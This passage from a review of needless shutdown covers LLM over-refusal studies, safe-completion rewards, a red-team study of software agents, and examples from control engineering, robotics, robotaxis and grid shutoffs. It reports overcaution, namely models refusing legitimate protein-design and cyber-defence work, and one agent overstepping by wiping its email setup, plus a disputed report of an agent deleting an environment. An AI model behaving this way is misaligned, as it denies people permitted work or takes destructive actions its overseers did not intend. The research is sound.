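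These models are mostly small. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on requests about protein design. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts, keeping the task the same within each set but changing the target protein. The first target was a harmless human protein, the second came from a dangerous microbe, and the third was a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly controlled organism. In May 2026 they gave all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. The refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

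Some refusals of the riskiest prompts may be right, but the model that refused 94.6 per cent of all the prompts must also have refused at least 84 per cent of the harmless ones. Each risk level makes up a third of the prompts, so this holds even if the model refused every prompt at the other levels.

Weidener and colleagues also calculated Youden's J, a measure of how well a model tells risky prompts from harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than its predecessors and was no better at detecting risky prompts. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models had the same recorded reason, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that standard templates were applied before prompts reached the model, rather than case-by-case judgement.

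A refusal does more harm when the model is one part of a longer process. In automated protein design, a language model may direct a chain of specialized tools, and a refusal at any step ends the run. If the model has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing each legitimate step, only about 60 per cent of ten-step runs will finish. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of such a process in which three of six leading models refused every task.

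Refusals can also hinder people who protect systems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from defenders in an authorized cyber defence competition. Requests that used attackers' vocabulary were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. Telling the model that the work was authorized made refusal more likely, and the most critical defensive tasks had the highest refusal rates. The study calls this "safety-induced denial-of-service", after attacks that make a system unavailable to its users.

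### Safe completions

OpenAI changed its training method in 2025 partly because of this problem. Its earlier models learned which requests to answer and which to refuse. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a model trained this way withholds harmless general information when a request looks suspicious, and gives full and possibly dangerous detail when the same request looks innocent. For instance, OpenAI's o3 refused a request for the specifications of a circuit to ignite fireworks material, but answered in full when the wording was more technical.

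The new method scores the answer itself. One grader assigns a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 0 is a serious violation of OpenAI's policy. Another assigns a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

A dangerous answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because its helpfulness, h, is low. A refusal that explains the reason and offers a useful alternative can score well, because h includes this indirect help. For example, if both refusals have a safety score of s = 1, a bare refusal with h = 0.1 earns 0.1, and one with good alternatives and h = 0.5 earns 0.5. The shutdown policy of giving only bare refusals therefore no longer gets the best score.

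Multiplication has its own weaknesses. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.5 also earns 0.5, so a fully helpful borderline violation gets the same reward as a half-helpful safe answer. A product also cannot favour a complete shutdown, even when one is right. For the example server, if s is 0 in a step with a breach and 1 otherwise, staying on earns 0.95 on average and switching off earns 0. If an attack raises the breach chance to 0.3, staying on still earns 0.7, although a designer who values a unit of service at 1 would rather switch the server off. Language models partly avoid this problem because a refusal can help the user, whereas a server that is off delivers nothing.

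OpenAI tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared their answers to prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 per cent of answers safe from the version trained with the new method, and 87 per cent from the version trained to refuse. They found the new method's version more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. The results were similar for o3 and its successor GPT-5, but those two models differ in many other ways.

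Automatic graders found the largest gain in helpfulness on malicious requests, more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, so a model trained to avoid bare refusals was bound to score higher. The human comparisons are better evidence because reviewers could prefer a bare refusal. The reviewers also favoured the new version when asked which answer better balanced helping and avoiding harm.

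The safe-completion method combines helpfulness and safety in a single reward. Safe RLHF, which Yuan and colleagues mention as an alternative, scores harm separately and sets a limit on it.

### Agents that removed a system to fix it

Language models that control software can end a service. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make such agents fail. Each agent had an owner and ran on its own virtual machine, with access to email, chat, files and the command line.

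A researcher gave a made-up password to an agent she did not own and asked it to keep the password secret. When the agent revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails. As she kept pressing, it proposed a "nuclear" option, resetting the whole email account on its machine. She approved this, and approved it again when the agent asked a second time. The agent then wiped its email setup and reported that the secret was gone.

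The agent had lost its access to email, and its owner had to reinstall the software by hand, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The agent was responding to a request for secrecy, not a numerical score, and it ended a service without achieving what it was asked to do. Shapira and colleagues note that it could have asked the researcher to change the password. The case shows that this behaviour is possible but not how often it happens, because the researchers were looking for failures and a person approved the reset.

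A commercial case is more disputed. Part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down in mid-December 2025. According to a Financial Times report summarized by The Standard, the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder, the Financial Times relied on four people familiar with the matter, and a senior employee described a second outage involving another Amazon tool.

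Amazon blamed user error in what GeekWire called an unusually pointed public rebuttal. It attributed the problem to a role with misconfigured access rights and argued that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It called the report of a second event entirely false.

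Both sides agree that service was interrupted in December. They disagree about the cause, and Amazon's published reply neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. The task the engineers had set and the other options Kiro had are not public either, so the outage cannot count as an established shutdown failure. If the newspaper's account is right, Kiro's plan included restoring the service after removing it, and the loss was the hours of downtime in between. Amazon has since made a second person's review mandatory for access to live systems, so an agent can still shut a service down, but not alone.

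## Cases from control engineering and operations research

Control engineers faced the problem of needless shutdown decades before anyone trained an agent to defend a computer network. Supervisory control theory, which dates from the 1980s, defines a good controller in a way that rules out needless shutdown, and designers of industrial protection systems count an unnecessary shutdown as a failure. Robots, driverless cars and power grids are harder cases, because the controller's estimate of the risk may be wrong or its owner may not be harmed by the loss of service.

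### Supervisors that leave room for work

Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, model a plant, such as a production line, as a generator of sequences of events. A supervisor observes these events and can disable some of them, such as the start of a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. The supervisor only permits or forbids events, and the plant determines which of the permitted events happens, as Reniers and Cai (2024) explain in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*.

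A supervisor that disables every event it can is often safe, for the same reason that an idle program obeys most prohibitions. The theory therefore sets further conditions. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) lists four properties of the supervisor that engineers look for:

- It is safe if no sequence of events that it allows breaks a requirement.
- It is controllable if it never relies on disabling an event that is outside its control. Formally, if the supervisor allows a sequence s, and the plant can follow s with an uncontrollable event u, then the supervisor must also allow su.
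- It is nonblocking if, after any allowed sequence, the plant can still reach a marked state. The designer marks the states that count as finishing a task.
- It is maximally permissive if it allows every sequence that any other safe, controllable and nonblocking supervisor allows.

A single most permissive solution exists because, if two supervisors each meet the first three conditions, so does one that allows every sequence either of them allows. Ramadge and Wonham therefore reduce the design problem to finding the largest controllable set of legal sequences.

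Teaching notes from the University of Verona use an example from the 1987 paper. Machine 1 takes workpieces from an endless supply and puts each finished piece into a buffer that holds one piece. Machine 2 takes pieces from the buffer and finishes them. Machine 1 must not finish a piece while the buffer is full, and machine 2 must not start while the buffer is empty. The supervisor can prevent either machine from starting but not from finishing.

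If we ignore breakdowns, the line has eight states, since each machine is idle or active and the buffer is empty or full. Suppose the line starts with both machines idle and the buffer empty, and this is the only marked state. All four supervisors below obey the buffer rules.

| Supervisor | States the line can reach | Nonblocking | Both machines can run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disables both starts | 1 | Yes | No |
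| Lets machine 1 fill the buffer but never starts machine 2 | 3 | No | No |
| Runs the machines strictly in turn | 4 | Yes | No |
| Maximally permissive | 6 | Yes | Yes |

The nonblocking condition rules out the supervisor that fills the buffer and then gets stuck, but not the shutdown policy, because a line that never starts stays in its marked state. Here, only the requirement of maximal permissiveness rules out shutdown. If the designer instead marked a state in which a finished piece has just left machine 2, the nonblocking condition would rule out shutdown too.

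The maximally permissive supervisor lets machine 1 start only when the buffer is empty, and machine 2 only when it is full. An algorithm can find these rules by removing every state from which an uncontrollable event could break a requirement or lead to a state already removed, and every state from which the line can no longer reach a marked state. It repeats these steps until no more states can be removed. In this example, it removes the two states in which machine 1 is active and the buffer is full, because machine 1 might finish before machine 2 makes room.

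Sometimes the algorithm removes the initial state as well, which leaves an empty solution. This means that no supervisor can meet the requirements, not even one that disables everything it can. Suppose a worker starts machine 1 by hand and the supervisor cannot prevent it. The worker could start it twice before machine 2 takes a piece, and the buffer would overflow. The designer then has to relax the requirement or change the plant, for instance by adding a lock to the start button.

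The theory does not prevent shutdown when every moment of operation carries some risk. In the server example, a breach is an uncontrollable event that can happen whenever the server is on. If the requirement is that no breach ever happens, the algorithm removes the "on" state. If the server starts off and "off" is a marked state, the maximally permissive supervisor keeps it off forever. If only "on" is marked, the solution is empty, which at least shows the designer that the requirement and the service conflict. The basic theory has no probabilities, so it cannot be used to weigh a 5 per cent risk against a unit of service.

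A permissive supervisor also does not guarantee output, since a line may stand idle even when both machines are free to start. Reniers and Cai extend the theory with events that the supervisor can force to occur before uncontrollable ones. They prove that a maximally permissive, nonblocking supervisor still exists in this setting and give an algorithm to compute it.

### Spurious trips and sensor voting

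A chemical reactor or turbine usually has a protection system separate from its ordinary controls. When a measurement such as pressure crosses a limit, the protection system automatically shuts down, or "trips", the plant. It can fail to trip the plant in a real emergency (a "demand"), or trip it when nothing is wrong (a "spurious trip"). A spurious trip stops production, and restarting a plant can itself be hazardous.

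With a single sensor, the designer can reduce missed emergencies only by accepting more spurious trips, and vice versa. Lowering the pressure limit that triggers a shutdown catches more emergencies, but it also shuts the plant down more often when nothing is wrong. A designer who counted only missed emergencies would keep lowering the limit until the plant never ran.

Extra sensors can ease the trade-off between missed demands and false trips. Suppose each channel (a sensor and its wiring) has a 0.01 chance of missing a real demand and a 0.05 chance per year of tripping falsely, and that channels fail independently. In a one-out-of-two system, either channel can trip the plant, while a two-out-of-three system requires at least two channels to agree.

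| Arrangement | Chance of missing a demand | Chance of a spurious trip per year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| One out of two | 0.01² = 0.0001 | 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 |
| Two out of two | 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 | 0.05² = 0.0025 |
| Two out of three | 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003 | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.0073 |

Adding only a second channel reduces one type of error but increases the other. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both. It misses about 1/34 as many demands as a single channel and causes about one-seventh as many spurious trips, so it is better however the designer weighs the two errors. Changing the weights in a score could not produce this improvement, because weights only determine which of the available arrangements or pressure limits scores best.

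The relative weights of missed demands and spurious trips still matter when neither arrangement is better on both. One-out-of-two voting misses fewer demands than two-out-of-three voting but causes more spurious trips. With one real demand a year, one-out-of-two voting would have the lower expected penalty only if a missed demand were weighted more than about 450 times as heavily as a spurious trip.

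The figure of 0.0073 is cautious because it counts any two false signals in the same year as a trip. If operators repair a faulty channel within a day, two false signals will rarely overlap. The figure for missed demands is optimistic because real channels often share a weakness, such as a blocked pipe that feeds all three sensors. If a tenth of each channel's misses came from a shared cause, the probability of all three failing together from that cause would be 0.001. The system would then miss about 0.0012 of demands, four times the figure in the table, and adding more identical sensors would hardly help.

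In Nyberg and colleagues' network tests, the fixed rule that acted on every alert had the same weakness as one-out-of-two voting, because a single false alert was enough to interrupt the service.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot moving through a crowd has a strict safety objective of not hitting anyone, which it can nearly always meet by standing still. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Trautman and Krause studied robots that stand still even when a person in the same place would walk through, which they called the freezing robot problem.

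One reason a robot may freeze in a crowd is that the range of positions its planner predicts for each pedestrian widens with every second it looks ahead. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), overly cautious predictions can together block every possible movement of the robot.

Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide faces three people walking towards it side by side in a corridor 3 metres wide. The people are each half a metre wide and evenly spaced. If the planner allows for each of them to drift 0.3 metres to either side, each blocks 1.1 metres of the corridor. The three blocked strips overlap and leave only 7.5 centimetres free at each wall.

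Better prediction does not solve this, because even if the planner knew exactly where everyone would walk, the gaps would be only 37.5 centimetres wide, too narrow for the robot. But people make room for each other, and if one of them moved 25 centimetres aside, the robot could pass. Trautman and Krause argued that the planner wrongly predicts people's paths as if the robot's path had no effect on them.

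Their remedy was to predict the paths of the robot and the pedestrians together. They used Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole curves, and added a term that lowers the probability of any set of paths in which two agents come too close. In the most probable sets, people and the robot make room for each other, and the robot follows its own path from such a set.

This remedy corrects the robot's model of the world without changing its safety objective. A larger reward for progress would also get the robot moving, but it would move despite still calculating a high risk of collision. The joint model is also risky, because a person looking at a phone may not step aside.

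*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that relies less on other people's cooperation. It predicts where pedestrians will go, identifies the zone where the robot would be likely to freeze or get in the way, and steers the robot around it early. The researchers combined it with a learned collision-avoidance method and tested it in simulation and on real robots indoors. In the hardest scenarios, the robots froze over 80 per cent less often than with earlier methods, and success rates rose by up to 50 per cent.

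### The Waymo stoppage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of Pacific Gas and Electric's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped. Fortune (2025) reported that some stood at intersections with their hazard lights blinking and others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them.

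The cars could handle dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat them as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a human before it proceeds. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the human advises the car on the safest action but does not drive it. The outage caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

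A backlog of requests can grow quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and usually receive 5. If an outage raises the number received to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait half an hour. Waymo has not published the real numbers. It also did not say how many cars got stuck, so the 7,000 successful crossings do not show how often the system failed.

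A single car that is unsure can reasonably wait for advice, because a stationary car seldom hurts anyone, though it can do harm if it blocks a fire engine. The rule works poorly when hundreds of cars apply it at once. As with identical sensors that share a weakness, one event triggered the same response across the fleet, and the human reviewers had capacity only for occasional, separate requests. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis blocked others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

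Waymo later suspended the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. City officials had asked residents to stay off the streets, so this planned shutdown was probably the right decision. It also did less harm than the unplanned stops because the cars left the traffic lanes.

The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It planned to give the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Like the joint predictions of Trautman and Krause, this information improves the controller's model of its situation but does not change the relative weight of safety and service.

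### Choosing which power lines to switch off

Power lines can start wildfires, especially when strong winds blow branches into them. A line that is switched off produces no sparks, so a safety objective that counts only fires started by the grid is best met by a blackout. Rhodes, Ntaimo and Roald (2020), in *Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages through Optimized Power Shut-Offs*, proposed a way to choose which parts of a grid to switch off. Their model looks for the choice that maximizes

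(1 − α) × D − α × R

D is the power delivered to customers, with optional extra weight for places such as hospitals. R is the total wildfire risk of all equipment that is still on. The weight α ranges from 0, where only delivered power counts, to 1, where only fire risk counts.

If the example server were scored this way, a step with the server on would score (1 − α) × 1 − α × 0.5, or 1 − 1.5α. The server should stay on when α is below two-thirds and turn off when α is above it. A grid has many parts, so its service can shrink gradually as α rises.

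Rhodes and colleagues tested the model on a standard network with 73 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They placed the network on an artificial risk map of the south-western United States, loosely based on a map of Southern California from October 2019. They gave areas a risk of 0, 1, 2 or 4, counted each 10-kilometre stretch of line separately, and doubled the risk for lower-voltage lines, whose corridors are narrower.

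The researchers compared the model with two simple rules based only on risk. One switches off every line above a risk threshold, and the other switches off a whole region. After applying either rule, they delivered as much power as possible through the rest of the network.

| Method | Wildfire risk | Power delivered (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 746.2 | 8,550 |
| Optimized, α = 0.01 | 319.5 | 8,540 |
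| Line threshold, medium risk | 332.8 | 8,220 |
| Optimized, α = 0.15 | 58.4 | 7,210 |
| Line threshold, low risk | 70.8 | 6,260 |
| Whole region off | 186.1 | 5,700 |

The optimized plan with α = 0.01 cut the risk by 57 per cent with a loss of only 10 megawatts. Switching off the whole region left a higher risk and lost more power than the optimized plan with α = 0.15, so no weight could justify it while that plan was available. Such a regional blackout would be a shutdown failure on the test network.

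At α = 1, the model switched everything off, even in areas with no assigned risk.

Rhodes and colleagues offer operators a range of plans rather than recommending a value of α, because the harms from fires and blackouts are hard to measure in the same units. An operator could instead maximize delivered power under a fixed limit on risk, as in a CMDP.

The optimized plans save power by removing spare connections, so a single further fault could cause a new outage. The model covers only one moment, so it doesn't account for the inspection that crews must do before switching a line back on, and it can't determine when to switch a line off. Research on intrusion response treats that timing question as an optimal stopping problem.

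A later model, in *Machine Learning Guided Optimal Transmission Switching to Mitigate Wildfire Ignition Risk* (2025), minimizes the power that customers lose, plus a small penalty for each line switched off. Solving the model exactly becomes very slow on large networks and over many time periods, so the paper uses machine learning to reach decisions faster.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, Raut, Zhao and Moreira (2026) trained an agent to choose which lines to switch. In their simulator, a line in a fire-prone area is more likely to fail when it carries more power, so the agent's choices change the risk. The agent is penalized for the energy it buys, each switch it operates and any customer demand it does not meet.

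They compared it with two fixed plans from an existing optimization method. One ignored the effect of power flow on risk, and the other assumed that risk rises in proportion to flow. In the simulator, risk jumped once the flow passed a threshold.

On a network with 54 buses and moderate thresholds, the agent's average cost was about $1,700 a day, compared with $1,842 to $1,912 for the plan that assumed proportional risk. That plan overestimated the danger of moderate flows and operated switches unnecessarily. However, we can learn little from this test about the value of service, because the $10 penalty for an unserved megawatt-hour equalled the price of buying one, and the score therefore barely favoured serving customers.

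On a network with 138 buses, the penalty for unserved demand was ten times the price of energy. Raut and colleagues simulated an extreme fire, in which a line in the danger area had up to a 90 per cent chance of failing if it carried more than a tenth of its capacity. The results per simulated day were:

| Policy | Average cost | Line failures |
|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | $327,615 | 0.20 |
| Fixed plan, risk proportional to flow | $396,996 | 1.14 |
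| Fixed plan, flow ignored | $1,136,818 | 11.06 |

The agent cut off four points on the network so that no power had to cross the danger area to reach them. It accepted this immediate loss of service to avoid larger losses later.

The agent had an advantage in the comparison because it trained on the true risk and could change its plan during the day. The reward has no term for burnt houses or deaths. A fire affects the score only through the lines it takes out of service, so a line that started a deadly fire but supplied few customers would hardly change it.

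### The California shutoffs of October 2019

In October 2019, PG&E carried out four power shutoffs to prevent wildfires, according to a decision by the state's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

| Dates | Counties | Customer accounts cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 October | 3 | 11,609 |
| 9–12 October | 35 | 735,440 |
| 23–25 October | 17 | 178,800 |
| 26–29 October | 30 | 967,700 |

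The total is nearly 1.9 million accounts, counting an account twice if it lost power twice. Adding the November shutoffs and those by two other companies brings the total to 2,153,906, including 76,978 accounts of customers who depended on electricity for medical needs.

The CPUC had considered the problem ten years earlier, in 2009, when it rejected a shutoff plan from San Diego Gas & Electric because the company had not shown that the benefits outweighed the harm. It stated that "operating a safe system also includes the reliable provision of electricity", since traffic signals, life support and water pumps all depend on power. Some of the harms it listed increase the danger from fire. Portable generators can start fires, pumps that supply water to firefighters may stop, and people may be unable to report a fire or receive an order to evacuate. A power grid can therefore cause harm when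 it is shut off as well as when it is running.

In June 2021, CPUC (2021) found that PG&E and the two other companies had not followed its guidelines in many of the 2019 shutoffs. It said they had focused on wildfire risk and had mostly not identified the dangers of cutting power or weighed them against the benefits. The companies disputed this, but they did not deny that their reports contained no record of weighing them. The regulator concluded that there may have been more shutoffs than necessary.

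The financial remedy resembles an availability penalty. Until the companies show that they have improved how they weigh the harm to the public, they may no longer recover from customers the revenue they lose on electricity they do not sell during a shutoff. Without this rule, a company could make up the lost sales through later bills, so a shutoff would cost it little revenue. PG&E had other reasons to take outages seriously, including the $86 million in bill credits that its shareholders paid at the governor's direction.

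The penalty is small, however. PG&E estimated its unrealized revenue from the 2019 shutoffs at $13.8 million, or about $7 for each time an account lost power. This figure is the value of the unsold electricity to the company, and it reflects little of the harm to a family that lost its refrigerated medicine.

In a separate case, the regulator also fined PG&E $106 million, less the bill credits, for how it carried out the shutoffs. CBS News reported that PG&E's outage maps were inaccurate and that the company gave no advance notice to about 50,000 customers, or to 1,100 in its programme for people with medical needs.

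The case for the shutoffs is strong. Rhodes and colleagues recount that a power line sparked the Camp Fire in 2018, which killed 84 people and caused an estimated $9.3 billion in damage to homes. After the first large shutoff in October 2019, PG&E found at least 100 places where wind had damaged the lines it had switched off or blown trees into them. Any of these could have started a fire, although most probably would not have.

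A rough calculation illustrates the tradeoff the regulator wanted the companies to consider. Suppose the largest shutoff cost each of the 967,700 affected accounts $500, or about $484 million in all. Assuming the only alternative was to leave all the power on, the shutoff was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of another fire as costly as the Camp Fire by more than 5.2 percentage points. The fire's cost here includes only damage to homes. The threshold would be lower if the calculation included deaths from such a fire and higher if it included deaths from the outage.

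A utility can also shut off some lines and leave others running. In October 2019, PG&E switched off the local distribution lines in one area but left on a high-voltage transmission line, which probably started the Kincade Fire. Customers there had both an outage and a fire. PG&E's statements suggest that it chose lines mainly by wind speed, fire risk and voltage. Rhodes and colleagues cite this case as a reason to assess each line by both its own risk and the power it delivers.

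## Penalties for lost availability

Designers usually penalize lost availability either by subtracting a penalty from the score or by multiplying the rest of the score by availability. Both methods can prevent a needless shutdown, but a policy that does nothing may then score well.

### Subtracting a penalty

The additive form is:

reward = −(harm) − w × (service lost)

The weight w sets how much harm counts as equal to one unit of lost service. In the server example, a step with the server on has an expected score of −0.5, and a step with it off scores −w. The agent therefore keeps the server on when w exceeds 0.5. This break-even weight equals the chance of a breach multiplied by the harm it causes, so it changes with the chance of a breach.

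If the penalty w for each unit of service lost equals v, the value of that unit to the designer, the agent ranks policies as the designer would. Rewarding the agent with w for each unit delivered has the same effect, as long as every run has the same length. If the agent can end the run early, the two schemes differ, because ending it avoids further penalties under the first but gives up further rewards under the second.

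Adjusting w cannot produce a chosen intermediate level of availability. If the server is on for a fraction p of the time, the average score per step is −0.5p − w(1 − p). This is linear in p, so the best choice is to keep the server always off when w is below 0.5 and always on when w is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every value of p scores the same.

The exact weight matters less when a partial response is available. In the earlier example of the attack on the server, the chance of a breach is 0.3 and the partial response is to serve only known customers.

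| Choice under attack | Service lost | Expected breach cost | Score, w = 0.1 | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully on | 0 | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Known customers only | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.16 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Off | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −1 | −6 |

Serving known customers scores best for any weight between 0.25 and about 4.8, so a designer unsure whether a unit of service is worth 1 or 4 would get the same behaviour with either value.

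### Multiplying by availability

The multiplicative form is:

score = availability × security

If the score is security multiplied by availability, a server that is off scores zero however secure it is. OpenAI's safe-completion reward has the same form, with helpfulness in place of availability. The designer does not have to choose a weight, but multiplying the two terms still fixes a trade-off between them.

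Suppose the attack is the same and the security factor is 0 in a step with a breach and 1 otherwise. Staying fully on still scores 0.7, switching off scores 0, and serving known customers scores 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396. The agent therefore stays fully on, which is the worst of the three choices for a designer with v = 1. This happens because the designer considers a breach ten times as bad as losing a step's service, while in the product a breach can only reduce one step's score to 0.

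A security factor that can go negative would account for larger harms, but it could also make shutdown the better choice again. If the factor is −9 in a step with a breach, staying fully on scores 0.7 − 2.7 = −2, while switching off still scores 0.

### Charging for defensive actions

In cyber defence, designers often penalize the defender's actions instead of measuring the service that users lose. Nyberg and Johnson subtract 1 point per step for each active defence. They set the penalty for losing a flag at 1.5 times the total time needed to compromise the network, so that losing one would subtract more points than enabling a defence at the start.

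For example, if the attack steps take 40 time steps in total, the penalty for losing a flag is 60 points. The penalty for keeping a defence on for the last 10 steps is 10 points, so it is worth enabling if it lowers the chance of losing a flag by more than one-sixth.

In tests on one small network with varying rates of faulty alerts, the learned defender scored −50 on average. A rule that enabled a defence whenever an alert reported an attack on what that defence protected scored −73, and random choices scored −72. But on networks with more than 20 attack steps, the rule did better than the learned defender.

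The penalty also does not rule out shutdown by accident. The learned policy picks each action at random according to the probabilities it assigns, and no action can switch a defence off again. Nyberg and Johnson point out that the defender could therefore eventually enable every defence even if the attacker did nothing. They suggest always taking the most probable action, or enabling a defence only when the policy assigns that action a high enough probability.

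### The CAGE 2 penalties

The Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) challenges are public competitions for automated network defenders. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe the second challenge, CAGE 2, in which the defender protects the network of a simulated factory. The penalties are:

| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Attacker controls a user machine | 0.1 per step |
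| Attacker controls a server | 1 per step |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 each time |
| Defender restores a machine | 1 each time |

Restoring a machine to a clean earlier state removes the attacker but interrupts the machine's users. Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues explain in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) that the restore penalty represents this disruption.

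If an intruder would otherwise stay where it is, restoring a server offsets the penalty for restoring it after one step, and restoring a user machine does so after ten. Restoring a user machine can offset its penalty sooner if it stops the intruder from reaching the operational server.

The defender has no shutdown action. The closest it can come is to restore a machine at every step, which would lose it 100 points over a 100-step game. The best entrants lost about 11 points against an attacker that headed straight for the operational server, and between 16 and 17 against one that explored the network first. The organisers also scored a defender that only restored machines and one that never acted. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), a baseline defender trained by reinforcement learning did significantly better than both.

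A third attacker in CAGE 2 does nothing, which tests whether the defender intervenes needlessly. Kiely and colleagues found that almost every entrant scored exactly zero against it, so these defenders restored nothing. Without the restore penalty, a defender that constantly restored machines would also have scored zero.

The organisers blocked another trivial strategy through the game's rules. The attacker starts with a foothold on one user machine, which the defender cannot restore. According to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022), this rule is there to prevent trivial defences. Without it, the defender could presumably restore that machine at the start, lose 1 point and face no further attack.

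The restore penalty is the same for every machine, although restoring the server that runs the factory would interrupt far more work than restoring an office computer. Hicks and colleagues use this example to show how very different events can receive the same reward.

The released simulator also failed to apply the breach penalty reliably for some types of exploit, according to *CybORG++* (2024), which corrects bugs in the simulator. Defenders trained on the original code therefore probably had less reason to restore machines than the published penalties suggest.

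The size of the penalties can affect how well an agent learns, even when the measurements are accurate. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) trained defenders with rescaled penalties, then scored them all on the original penalties. The table shows average scores over 100 steps.

| Penalties during training | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
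|---|---|---|
| Original | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Penalties of 1 and 10 multiplied by 10, 0.1 unchanged | −15.7 | −42.2 |

Uneven scaling reduced the penalty for an intruder on a user machine relative to the other penalties, and the defender performed much worse against the exploring attacker. But dividing every penalty by 10 hurt performance about as much, although it does not change which policy is best. The poor result with uneven scaling may therefore come from difficulty in learning as well as from the new trade-off. Bates and colleagues suggest that very small penalties give the agent too weak a signal.

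### Measuring what users lose

The CAGE 4 challenge includes simulated users. According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), these users can work on any system in the network, and occasionally one falls for a phishing message and lets the attacker in. A team of defenders loses points when users cannot reach the resources they need, so blocking a connection should lose the team few points if nobody is using it and more if many users depend on it.

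In CAGE 4, defenders lose points for users' lost work, for services users cannot reach and for the attacker's disruptions, as Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) describe in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. A do-nothing policy scores about −6,593, far below two published defenders, KEEP (−191) and H-MARL Expert (−131). In Nyberg and colleagues' cyber range trial, however, doing nothing ranked first against one attacker.

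Rice and colleagues also found that each order to restore a machine costs 1 point, a charge that the challenge's published reward tables do not list. They calculated how much of each defender's loss came from it in a direct comparison:

| Points lost per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Restore charge | 77.5 | 37.2 |
| Everything else | 109.9 | 99.2 |
| Total | 187.3 | 136.4 |

H-MARL Expert scores 51 points higher than the other defender. About 40 of those points come from the restore charge, because it orders fewer restores, and the rest come from doing somewhat better on everything else.

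The penalty can also apply when nothing happens on the network. A restore takes five steps, and the simulator discards any new order to a defender that is still busy but still deducts the point. Both published defenders normally check whether they are busy before issuing an order. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in H-MARL Expert, it carried out the same actions at every step, but its score fell by 146 points.

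They then added a scripted supervisor that could see the true state of the network and order restores. With H-MARL Expert, the supervisor's orders improved the rest of the score by 21.7 points but added 46.0 points in penalties, so the total fell. When the supervisor waited until a defender was free, its orders improved the rest of the score by 28.7 points and added 25.4 points in penalties, so the total rose slightly.

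A comment in the simulator's code describes the deduction as a flat penalty for a machine's downtime. The defenders already lose points when users cannot work, so the score may count some downtime twice.

Rice and colleagues recommend penalizing the agent only for orders that the simulator accepts, and reporting the number of restores alongside the score. Hicks and colleagues advise researchers to track what happens on the network, because an average reward shows only how well the agent optimized that reward. They also recommend basing simulated users on real activity logs where possible, since a defender could otherwise learn to protect the wrong services.

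### Deciding when to stop a service

A defender must also decide how sure to be of an attack before interrupting service. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which an agent watches a random process and chooses the best moment to act.

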